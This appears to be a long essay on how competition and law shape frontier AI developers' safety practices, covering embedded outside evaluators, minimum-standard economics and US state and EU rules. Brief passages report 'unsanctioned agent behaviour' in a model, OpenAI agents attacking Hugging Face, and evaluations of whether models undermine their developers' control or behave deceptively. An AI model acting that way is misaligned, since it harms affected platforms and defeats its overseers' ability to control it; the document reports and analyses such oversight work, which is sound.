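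There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a developer that refuses to give the same help protects fewer people and still loses customers. However, Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

OpenAI's conditions limit that decline somewhat. Suppose three developers have comparable models and safeguards worth 10, 8 and 4 units. If the first two have OpenAI's clause, each may be able to lower its safeguards to just above 4, but no further. The least careful developer thus determines how far the others can lower theirs, even if it has never signed a commitment or published a framework.

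### The missing test of Mythos 5.1

Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic broke with another voluntary practice on September 1, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access.

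Anthropic gave no public reason for refusing Britain access to its new model. It declined to comment to the Financial Times, whose report Minval Politika retells in Russian in *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody had confirmed this. The suspicion was plausible because in June Washington had temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic had also said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

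Anthropic's decision to withhold the model from the institute is poor evidence of a race to the bottom. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time, according to a British government spokesperson quoted by ITPro, so Anthropic wasn't matching a less careful rival. If Washington did ask Anthropic to withhold the model, the pressure came from a government, not the market. The episode does show how easily a voluntary practice can end. The institute had recently published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in the earlier Mythos 5, and the public lost that check on the next model without an explanation.

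### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Less than two weeks after that release, Anthropic made a much more demanding promise. In a September 12 essay calling for the industry to slow down, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, speak to staff and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

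Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do likewise, whereas the company had taken three months to follow Anthropic's safety framework. The two companies took longer to carry out their promises, and have done so on different terms.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, were getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

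| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four agreed questions |
| Publication | No veto over findings; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
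| Right to object | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions and access limits affected its conclusions |

The details about METR come from a Reuters story that CNA published as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those about Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the agreements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

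Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether its safeguards would detect such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

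This access is useful and no law compelled it, but it falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

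OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In the meantime, evaluators may find it hard to get candid answers. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this.

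Anthropic also gives evaluators different levels of access. METR has the highest of three levels, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest, which requires Anthropic's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that a group of evaluators has published a letter opposing other significant business ties of this kind. Before the METR agreement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

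Competition makes it harder for developers to let outsiders examine their work. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the project began before the September pledge and was separate from it.

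McCandlish's concern is serious, because publishing a method for faster AI research could make the race more dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing. METR could still publish conclusions that Anthropic might not have chosen to publicise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Customers could not have got an outside judgement like this from a safety framework alone.

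Competition alone doesn't explain the spread of embedded evaluators. OpenAI was under heavy political pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI cited when it announced its programme. California sued OpenAI in the same week, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI may have copied the practice from Anthropic, but fear of governments gave it a reason to act quickly.

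### Whether a race to the top can reach every developer

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competitive pressure can improve safety but objects that it doesn't get every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough. He calls this the adoption problem and points to the 17 months Meta took to follow Anthropic's framework. In his view, a race to the top must be combined with "lifting up the floor", because competition alone is too unreliable as models become more dangerous.

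Anthropic can reply that it never claimed a race to the top would be enough, and Adler says he knows of no such claim. The company moved closer to his position in version 3.0 of its policy, which separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Amodei's September essay also called for coordination between companies and governments, which goes beyond setting an example.

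Another possible reply is that the leaders matter most, because the most capable models are the most dangerous. If the leading developers adopt a practice, most of the benefit may come before the last company joins. A simple calculation partly supports this. If each of five developers has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. If four of them cut their own chance to 1%, the total falls to about 9%, without any agreement from the fifth.

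But the fifth developer now accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. If its risk also fell to 1%, the total would fall to about 5%. The calculation also depends on the four careful developers keeping their place in the market. If their precautions slow them down and so let the fifth gain customers and computing power, its models may become more capable and its chance of causing a disaster may rise.

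Early adopters can still help with the developers that hold out. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one developer commits to a measure, others find it harder to call the measure impractical. This gives customers, employees and legislators a better argument, but they still need leverage over a reluctant company. A developer can ignore the example for a long time if it has a large income from other products or an owner who doesn't care what safety researchers think.

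Raising the least careful developer's standards would also limit how far the others could lower theirs under the clauses that tie their safeguards to rivals' conduct. In the example with safeguards worth 10, 8 and 4 units, if the third developer moved up to 7, by choice or because a law required it, the first two could no longer use its conduct to justify going below 7.

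## What a legal minimum does to developers already above it

Suppose a law made the least careful of those three developers raise its safeguards from 4 units to 7. The developer at 10 would already comply, and could stay at 10, drift down towards 7, or improve to keep its lead. A legal minimum forces only the firms below it to change, so its effect on the most careful firm depends on how that firm reacts to a safer rival.

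Economists have studied the same problem in other industries, where they call a legal minimum a "minimum quality standard". In their models, "quality" means anything buyers want more of, so it includes safety if buyers want safety.

### Why the better firm may improve too

In the best-known result, a minimum standard leads a firm already above it to raise its quality further, so regulation and competition reinforce each other. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studies firms that choose a quality, pay a fixed cost that rises with it, and then compete on price. When two products are equally good, buyers take the cheaper one, and the firms undercut each other until neither makes a profit. A firm with a clearly better product can charge more to the buyers who care most about quality and leave the rest to its rival. A minimum standard narrows this gap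 by raising the weaker product's quality, which lowers prices. The better firm then improves its own product to restore some of the gap.

A simple two-firm version, which Liao (2008) sets out in *A Note on Market Coverage in Vertical Differentiation Models with Fixed Costs*, gives an idea of the size of the effect. It assumes that:

1. Each buyer buys one product or none. A buyer with taste *t* gains *t* × quality − price, and buyers' tastes are spread evenly, here between 0 and 1.
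2. The firms choose their qualities at the same time, *H* for the better firm and *L* for the weaker one. A quality of *s* costs *s*²/2, however many buyers the firm serves.
3. The firms then choose prices, and buyers who know both qualities and both prices pick whatever suits them best.

Buyers with the strongest taste for quality choose the better product, those in the middle choose the weaker one, and the rest buy nothing. Once each firm has found its best price given the other's, their revenues are:

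better firm: 4*H*²(*H* − *L*) / (4*H* − *L*)²

weaker firm: *HL*(*H* − *L*) / (4*H* − *L*)²

Both revenue formulas contain *H* − *L*, so both revenues are zero if the qualities are equal. Each firm picks the quality that maximizes its revenue minus its cost. The table compares the results without a rule and with a minimum quality of 0.08.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Better firm's quality | 0.253 | 0.260 |
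| Weaker firm's quality | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| Better firm's price | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Weaker firm's price | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Share of buyers who buy something | 79% | 81% |
| Better firm's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0190 |
| Weaker firm's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |

Without a rule, the better firm stops at a quality of 0.253, where a little more quality would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. When the rule raises the rival's quality to 0.08, extra quality earns the better firm slightly more than before, so it improves to about 0.260, where the added cost and revenue are equal again.

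So regulation and private effort reinforce each other here, but only slightly. The weaker firm, which the law compelled to improve, gains 0.032, and the better firm adds 0.006, about a fifth as much. Buyers also pay about 12% less per unit of quality for either product, and they gain more in total than the two firms lose.

A stricter minimum can undo the better firm's increase in quality. If the minimum is above about 0.096, twice the quality the weaker firm would have chosen without a rule, that firm can't cover its costs and leaves the market. If no new firm enters, the better firm has no competitor to differentiate itself from, so it cuts its quality to 0.25, slightly below the level it chose without a rule, and sets a price at which only half the buyers buy.

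### When the better firm barely moves or falls back

In some industries, firms commit to a quantity in advance and the price adjusts until they sell it. Frontier developers do something similar when they order computing capacity years ahead, although they also set prices. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) finds that a mild minimum quality standard always lowers total welfare when firms compete this way, the opposite of Ronnen's conclusion.

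Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, rework Valletti's case and find that the better firm still raises its quality, by at most 0.055 units for each unit the weaker firm adds. The effect on welfare still turns negative, because firms that limit their output keep prices well above cost even when their products are similar, so moving the products closer together adds little competition. The weaker product's price rises faster than its quality, and some buyers drop out. Both firms lose profit, and together they lose more than buyers gain.

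Welfare in this calculation means the gains of firms and their customers. It leaves out bystanders, whom laws on catastrophic risk mainly exist to protect. A rule that failed Valletti's test could still be worth having if it made a disaster less likely.

More competitors can also change the better firm's response. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) describes an earlier model by Scarpa in which three firms compete on price. A minimum standard forces the weakest firm to raise its quality, and the middle firm improves to stay ahead of it. That brings the middle firm closer to the best one, and price competition becomes so intense that the best firm lowers its quality to save money. In Pezzino's own model, three firms compete on quantity. For each unit of quality the weakest firm adds, the best firm gains about 0.01 units and the middle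 firm loses about 0.01.

The best firm can also fall back when there are only two, if buyers care about more than quality. In *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (2003), Garella lets products differ in brand or design too, so some buyers would choose the weaker product even at the same price. If *T* measures how strongly buyers hold to their favourite brand, the better firm's best choice is:

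*H* = (3*T* − *L*) / (9*T* − 1)

A higher *L* now lowers *H*. Quality is a fixed investment whose return depends on the number of customers and the margin on each. When the rival improves, the better firm loses some customers and has to lower its price, so the same investment earns less.

At *T* = 0.5, when the weaker firm's quality costs 50% more to produce, the better firm chooses a quality of 0.373 and the weaker firm chooses 0.196. A legal minimum of 0.25 forces the weaker firm to raise its quality by 0.054, and the better firm responds by lowering its own by 0.015, which offsets about 28% of the increase. The average quality that buyers get still rises in this case, but Garella shows that it can fall, most likely when the better firm initially had a large market share.

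Frontier AI probably looks more like Garella's market than Ronnen's. Companies weigh safety alongside coding ability, price and compatibility with software they already own. There are also more than two developers. Both facts make it less certain that the most careful developer will respond to a legal minimum by improving, though it doesn't fall all the way to the minimum in any of these economic models.

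### What buyers have to see and want

All the results so far depend on buyers knowing how safe each product is before they buy it. If they can't tell, a developer has to rely on its reputation, and it works carefully because customers who later discover careless work will stop paying extra. *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) shows that competition can destroy this incentive. When firms compete for market share, prices can fall until the premium for high quality is gone, and a firm with no premium to lose has no commercial reason to keep its quality up.

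Suppose a developer can save $2 million by skipping tests whose absence customers will notice only next year. If its reputation earns it an extra $500,000 a year, worth about $5 million at 10% interest, it will do the tests. If price competition has cut that amount to $100,000 a year, worth about $1 million, it will skip them. In the second case, a legal minimum stops the developer from cutting the tests it covers if inspectors can see skipped tests that customers can't, but it doesn't protect tests above the minimum.

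Buyers must also want safety. They have much less reason to pay for protection from a catastrophe than from ordinary faults, because most of a catastrophe's victims would not be the developer's customers. In the two-firm example, if every buyer valued safety half as much, both firms would provide half as much. If buyers cared about only a tenth of the harm, the better firm would choose a safety level of 0.025 instead of 0.253.

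Ronnen treats harm to others as an argument for minimum standards and gives safety products as an example. The argument is right about the level of safety, because firms that answer only to their customers will provide too little. But harm to others also weakens his mechanism for firms already above the minimum, which relies on them improving to stand out to customers. A developer that works on catastrophic risk because its founders are worried, or because it fears lawsuits, isn't trying to stand out, so it has no reason to do more merely because a rival has caught up.

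The effect of a minimum also depends on how much buyers value safety relative to everything else a product offers. Kuhn (2007), in *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly*, adds a baseline benefit that buyers get from a product whatever its quality. For an AI model, the baseline benefit would be capability and the quality would be safety. According to Napel and Oldehaver's survey, a minimum raises the combined gains of firms and buyers in Kuhn's model only if the baseline benefit is small compared with the value of quality. Most people who pay for frontier models pay mainly for capability, so that condition can't be assumed to hold.

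A legal minimum can still encourage careful developers to do more on safety, even if customers don't reward them for it. In the two-developer race described earlier, one developer devoted more effort to safety when the other had to slow down. The minimum has this effect only if it slows down the less careful developer. A rule that developer could satisfy by writing documents would not change the race.

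### Passing the work down the supply chain

For many AI products, a frontier developer builds a general model and another company adapts it for hospitals, banks or schools. Legislators have to decide which of the two companies to bind, and a poor choice can make the finished product less safe than it would have been with no law.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach this result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Their game has four steps:

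1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, for the company that adapts the model, or for both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer gets a share *d*, and the adapting company gets the rest.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level *g*.
4. The adapting company raises the product to a final safety level *f*, which can't be lower than *g*.

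Either company can also walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the only feature that earns revenue, and the payoffs are:

developer: *d* × *r* × *f* − *c*₀*g*²

adapting company: (1 − *d*) × *r* × *f* − *c*₁(*f* − *g*)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each company. The table shows the results when *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Laufer and colleagues prove by example that a minimum of 0.49 can backfire when the companies renegotiate the split after the law, but the same minimum also backfires with a fixed equal split.

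| Minimum for developer | Minimum for finished product | Developer's work | Adapting company's work | Final safety | Profits (developer, adapting company) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245, 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41, 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13, 0.31 |
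| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Without a law, the developer can't leave all the safety work to its partner. If it did nothing, the adapting company would contribute only 0.25, and the developer would share the revenue from a poor product. With a safety minimum of 0.49 on the finished product, the developer can do nothing, because its partner must make up the difference and still earns slightly more by complying than by walking away. The developer then stops doing any safety work, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been without the law.

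The rule backfires when the minimum is below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway and the developer earns more by leaving its partner to comply than by contributing as before. With an equal revenue split, minimums between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that, if costs rise with the square of the work, some harmful minimum exists for every split that gives both companies a share. The harmful range is wider when the developer takes a larger share.

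Binding both companies works much better. With minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, final safety doubles and both companies earn more than without a law. Each would have liked to promise the other more safety work, but the adapting company moves last and would have broken its promise. The law makes the promise credible, much as a common speed cap did in the race. A strict minimum on the finished product alone would also bring safety to 1, but it would leave the adapting company with no profit.

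Laufer and colleagues also ran nearly 50,000 simulated games in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. In these games too, some rules lower safety and some benefit both companies. When the law binds only the adapting company and combining safety and performance is expensive, the developer improves performance and the adapting company handles safety.

In practice, this crowding out depends on what the adapting company can do. It can replace some of the developer's work, for example by filtering a chatbot's answers or testing them against hospital records. But it can't protect the developer's computers against theft of the AI model or find out whether the AI model behaved deceptively in training, so those jobs would go undone if a law left them to the adapting company. The three American state laws avoid the weak arrangement in this model because they put their duties on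 frontier developers. A country that regulated only the uses of AI, to spare its developers, would be much closer to that arrangement.

### When a fine becomes a price

People sometimes behave well because they feel they should, and a penalty can weaken that feeling. The usual evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late, and a teacher had to wait with their children. The contract set no penalty for lateness.

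For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70 at the time, for each child whose parent came ten or more minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. In week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine.

| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
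|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centres removed it. A common explanation is that parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now felt they were paying for her time. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what the parents learned. Before the fine, a parent who was late too often might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. The fine led parents to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and cancelling it didn't bring back the fear.

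The day-care finding may not be robust. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the same situation to people in online surveys for *Is a Fine Still a Price?* and asked how late they expected to be. People expected to be less late when there was a fine, and the researchers didn't find the change in moral attitudes that would support the popular explanation. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because people may not behave as they predict in a survey. Still, a study of ten day-care centres is too little evidence for a rule about how companies respond to law.

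Unlike the parents, a frontier developer already pays lawyers to work out what a violation would cost, so a fine is less likely to change how it thinks about violations. The Haifa fine also penalised lateness, whereas a developer above a legal minimum pays nothing. And because the study counted late arrivals rather than late parents, it doesn't show whether punctual parents started coming late or the usual latecomers came late more often. Only the first would closely parallel careful developers doing less.

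The explanation about information carries over more easily. Without a law, a developer may worry about how governments would react to a scandal. A law with a maximum fine of $1 million could make that worry look exaggerated, and the developer could treat the fine as a cost of releasing early. Gneezy and Rustichini think that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness. A law can also avoid setting a price by allowing consequences worse than the fine, such as court orders or a power to stop a release.

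Feelings of obligation affect employees more than the company as a whole. Some safety researchers take the job because they think the work is important. If managers start to judge safety projects by whether the law requires them, these researchers may lose interest or leave, even though the company's budget hasn't changed. But a legal duty can also give them a stronger argument when a product team wants to cut a test. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the law requires work the researchers consider useful.

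The last column of the Haifa table suggests a further risk, that developers might not return to their earlier practices if a legislature passed a safety law and later repealed it. They would have learned what regulators were prepared to enforce, and managers who had replaced their own judgement with a checklist might not go back to using their judgement.

### When compliance looks like safety

A careful developer can charge more than an unknown rival partly because customers fear that the rival is dangerous. A legal minimum reduces that fear, so customers will pay less for extra safety.

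A legal minimum may lead a more careful developer to lower its standard to that minimum, because customers will pay less for extra care. Suppose a business expects to lose $2,000 a year from faults if it uses a careful developer's model. It can't tell how careful a rival is, and thinks the rival's model could cause losses anywhere between $2,000 and $12,000, or $7,000 on average. It will pay up to $5,000 more for the careful developer's model, enough to cover the $3,000 per customer that the extra care costs the developer. Now a law ensures that no model causes losses above $6,000. The business expects an average loss of $4,000 from the rival's model and will pay only $2,000 extra, so the careful developer can no longer recover its $3,000.

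Whether the law makes customers safer on average depends on how harmful the rival's model was before. If it was actually causing losses of $12,000 and each developer had half the customers, the average loss falls from $7,000 to $6,000. If it was causing losses of $8,000, the average rises from $5,000 to $6,000. In that second case the law does harm because customers are better informed about the worst they could get.

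The customers in this example understand the law correctly. Others might assume that all models that comply are equally safe, and would then pay nothing extra for a safer one. Developers whose safety work goes little further than the law requires would have an incentive to encourage that mistake.

Garella's paper models the same effect formally. An established firm faces a new one whose quality buyers can judge only roughly. A legal minimum that both firms already exceed still affects them, because buyers can now rule out the worst possibilities about the newcomer and so expect more from it. The newcomer raises its quality, and the established firm lowers its own. In another case, where buyers are unsure about two established firms with the same costs, a low minimum can lead both to improve. Garella regards these results as rather special, so they show only that a low minimum can have these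 effects.

Shared reputations give careful developers a reason to welcome a legal minimum. *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality* (McQuade, Salant and Winfree, 2009) studies goods such as fruit and vegetables whose producer the buyer can't identify. A careful grower bears the whole cost of its care but shares the resulting reputation with all growers, and minimum standards improve welfare. Companies that buy a frontier model know who made it, but patients who talk to a hospital's chatbot may not, and after a serious accident they may distrust all such systems. A careful developer would then gain from a law that prevented a rival's accident, and might find it easier to sell safety to customers who still trusted the technology.

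A legal minimum works only if firms comply with it. *Minimum quality standard regulation*, a paper on standards that are hard to enforce, cites research in which about 20% of American child care centres broke rules such as limits on group size, often by a wide margin. It also cites an estimate that 27% of Californian nursing homes fell short of minimum staffing. If a quarter of firms break a standard that customers believe everyone meets, customers stop paying for extra safety without getting the protection that was supposed to replace it.

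If a law certifies only compliance, customers can't tell a developer at 7 from one at 10. Published test results or a graded score let them see the difference, so the developer at 10 can still charge for it. California's disclosure duties give customers some of this detail. The Illinois audits could too, but not if buyers read only the auditor's verdict on compliance, which doesn't show who exceeds the standard.

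## How law turns voluntary safety policies into duties

The American frontier laws mostly let developers choose their own minimum standards, whereas the economic models of minimum standards assume that a legislature chooses them. Each large developer must write its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking that framework. For example, a developer that promises 10 units of safety work could break the law by doing 9, while a rival that promises 4 could comply by doing 4.

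### From a promise to an offence

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "We will test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons before we release it". A developer that skipped the test in 2024 risked bad press and awkward questions from customers. Since January 2026, it has also risked a lawsuit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turns the promise into a duty in four steps:

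1. A large developer must write and publish a framework on ten topics, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it protects its model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.
2. It must "implement" and "comply with" that framework.
3. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework and of the other steps it took to follow it.
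4. If it doesn't comply, the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is.

A developer that skips a test its framework requires and then claims to have followed the framework commits a second offence, because SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to this ban, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework could still be liable for not following it.

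SB 53 does more to stop a developer from lying about its safeguards than from weakening them. A developer can rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this allows it to drop the biological test, release the model the next day and explain the change almost a month later. An attentive reader might notice sooner, because the summary published with the model could not truthfully include the test.

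### What the legal texts fix and what they leave open

New York and Illinois use the same four steps. The EU relies on a code of practice that developers can choose to sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | What the developer decides | What the text fixes | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Danger thresholds, tests and safeguards | Ten topics, a summary at each release, incident reports | Attorney general; the state's emergency office receives reports | $1 million per violation |
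| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same topics, "in detail" | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same topics, plus a yearly audit | Independent auditor; emergency agency; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Whether to sign; its own limits on acceptable risk | Ten safety and security commitments | The European Commission's AI Office | The AI Act's fines, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

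None of the three states sets a capability threshold, a minimum safeguard or an acceptable level of risk. A developer could comply even if it defined "dangerous" so narrowly that its safeguards never applied. New York requires somewhat more precision than California. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The bill, as introduced, also lets the new office add reporting and publication requirements, so New York could require more without another statute. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

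California and New York both cut their maximum fines by 90%. A late amendment to SB 53 lowered California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. New York had originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In all three states, the penalty clause covers only large developers. The laws also prohibit smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause sets no fine for them if they do.

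An attorney general has to find out that a developer broke its promise before suing. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits and that California also reserves the civil penalties for its attorney general, so customers and rivals can complain but can't collect a fine. Employees are better placed to notice a skipped test, and California and Illinois protect safety staff who report a violation. Large developers must also give those staff an anonymous internal channel for reports and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

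Some of the most useful information never reaches customers. Developers often use a powerful model internally for months before they sell it, and the three laws require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. California's bill originally made these assessments public, but the late amendments made them confidential. Competition therefore can't reward a developer for careful internal use, and the state has to check that use alone.

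The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will add an outside audit from 2028. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may insist that auditors work on its premises and take no copies. The auditor must describe and explain any material departure from the act's requirements, and must assess whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have the power to do their job. That assessment could be valuable, because Stelling and colleagues found that internal governance was one of the weakest parts of developers' frameworks compared with the best available practice.

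Cooley describes the Illinois audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes operate as intended. But the developer still decides what those processes are intended to do. An auditor can report that a developer skipped a test it promised in its framework, but has no standard for failing a framework that includes too few tests.

### What the EU Code adds, and who signed it

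The EU Code specifies more of what a safety policy must contain. Ten of its 12 commitments are in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models above the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. That chapter concerns perhaps 5 to 15 companies worldwide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Signatories commit to writing a safety framework, which the American state laws also require, but the Code also lists risks that every signatory must assess. These include harmful manipulation, which the American definitions of catastrophic risk leave out.

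Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. This means less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

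As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (July 2025). Outlook Business (2025) reports that xAI considers the Code's rules on transparency and copyright harmful. Meta did not sign, though the AI Act still binds it. According to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, Meta argued that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI.

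xAI rejected two chapters and accepted the one about catastrophic dangers, which suggests that it didn't see the safety commitments as a serious handicap against its rivals. It may also have reasoned that the AI Act required most of the work anyway.

### Why a legal duty can make a promise worth more

A promise changes what customers and rivals do only if they believe it, and a penalty for breaking it gives them a reason to.

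Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has promised a six-week safety test before each release, and that half of all broken promises come to light. Without a law, the bad press from a exposed breach costs the developer $10 million in lost contracts. The expected cost of breaking the promise is therefore $5 million, and the developer will cut the test short whenever an early release is worth more than that. Now suppose a law makes the breach an offence. Customers can't easily dismiss a court's finding, so the developer loses $20 million in contracts and pays a $1 million fine. The expected cost rises to $10.5 million, so the developer now also keeps its promise when an early release is worth between $5 million and $10.5 million.

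Regulation and competition reinforce each other here. The fine accounts for only $0.5 million of the increase, and customers account for the other $5 million because the law has given them better evidence. If customers didn't care about the finding, the law would add so little that it would hardly delay a release. Even with the customers' share, the total is tiny compared with the prize in a race for the most capable AI. The developer that broke the common speed cap in the five-developer race gained $5.4 billion if the prize was worth $100 billion.

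### A model of pledges with penalties

The developer in the example has already made its promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether developers would make such a promise if they could refuse, and what happens when only those who made it face a penalty.

In the model, two developers race over many rounds, and each is either careful or careless throughout. Care takes money and time, so a careless developer moves *s* times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and they share it if they finish together. A careless developer also has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

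The table shows what each developer earns when *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 60%, on a scale where two careful developers get 1 each. It leaves out the small costs and earnings along the way.

| | Other developer is careful | Other developer is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 |
| Careless | 1.2 | 0.6 |

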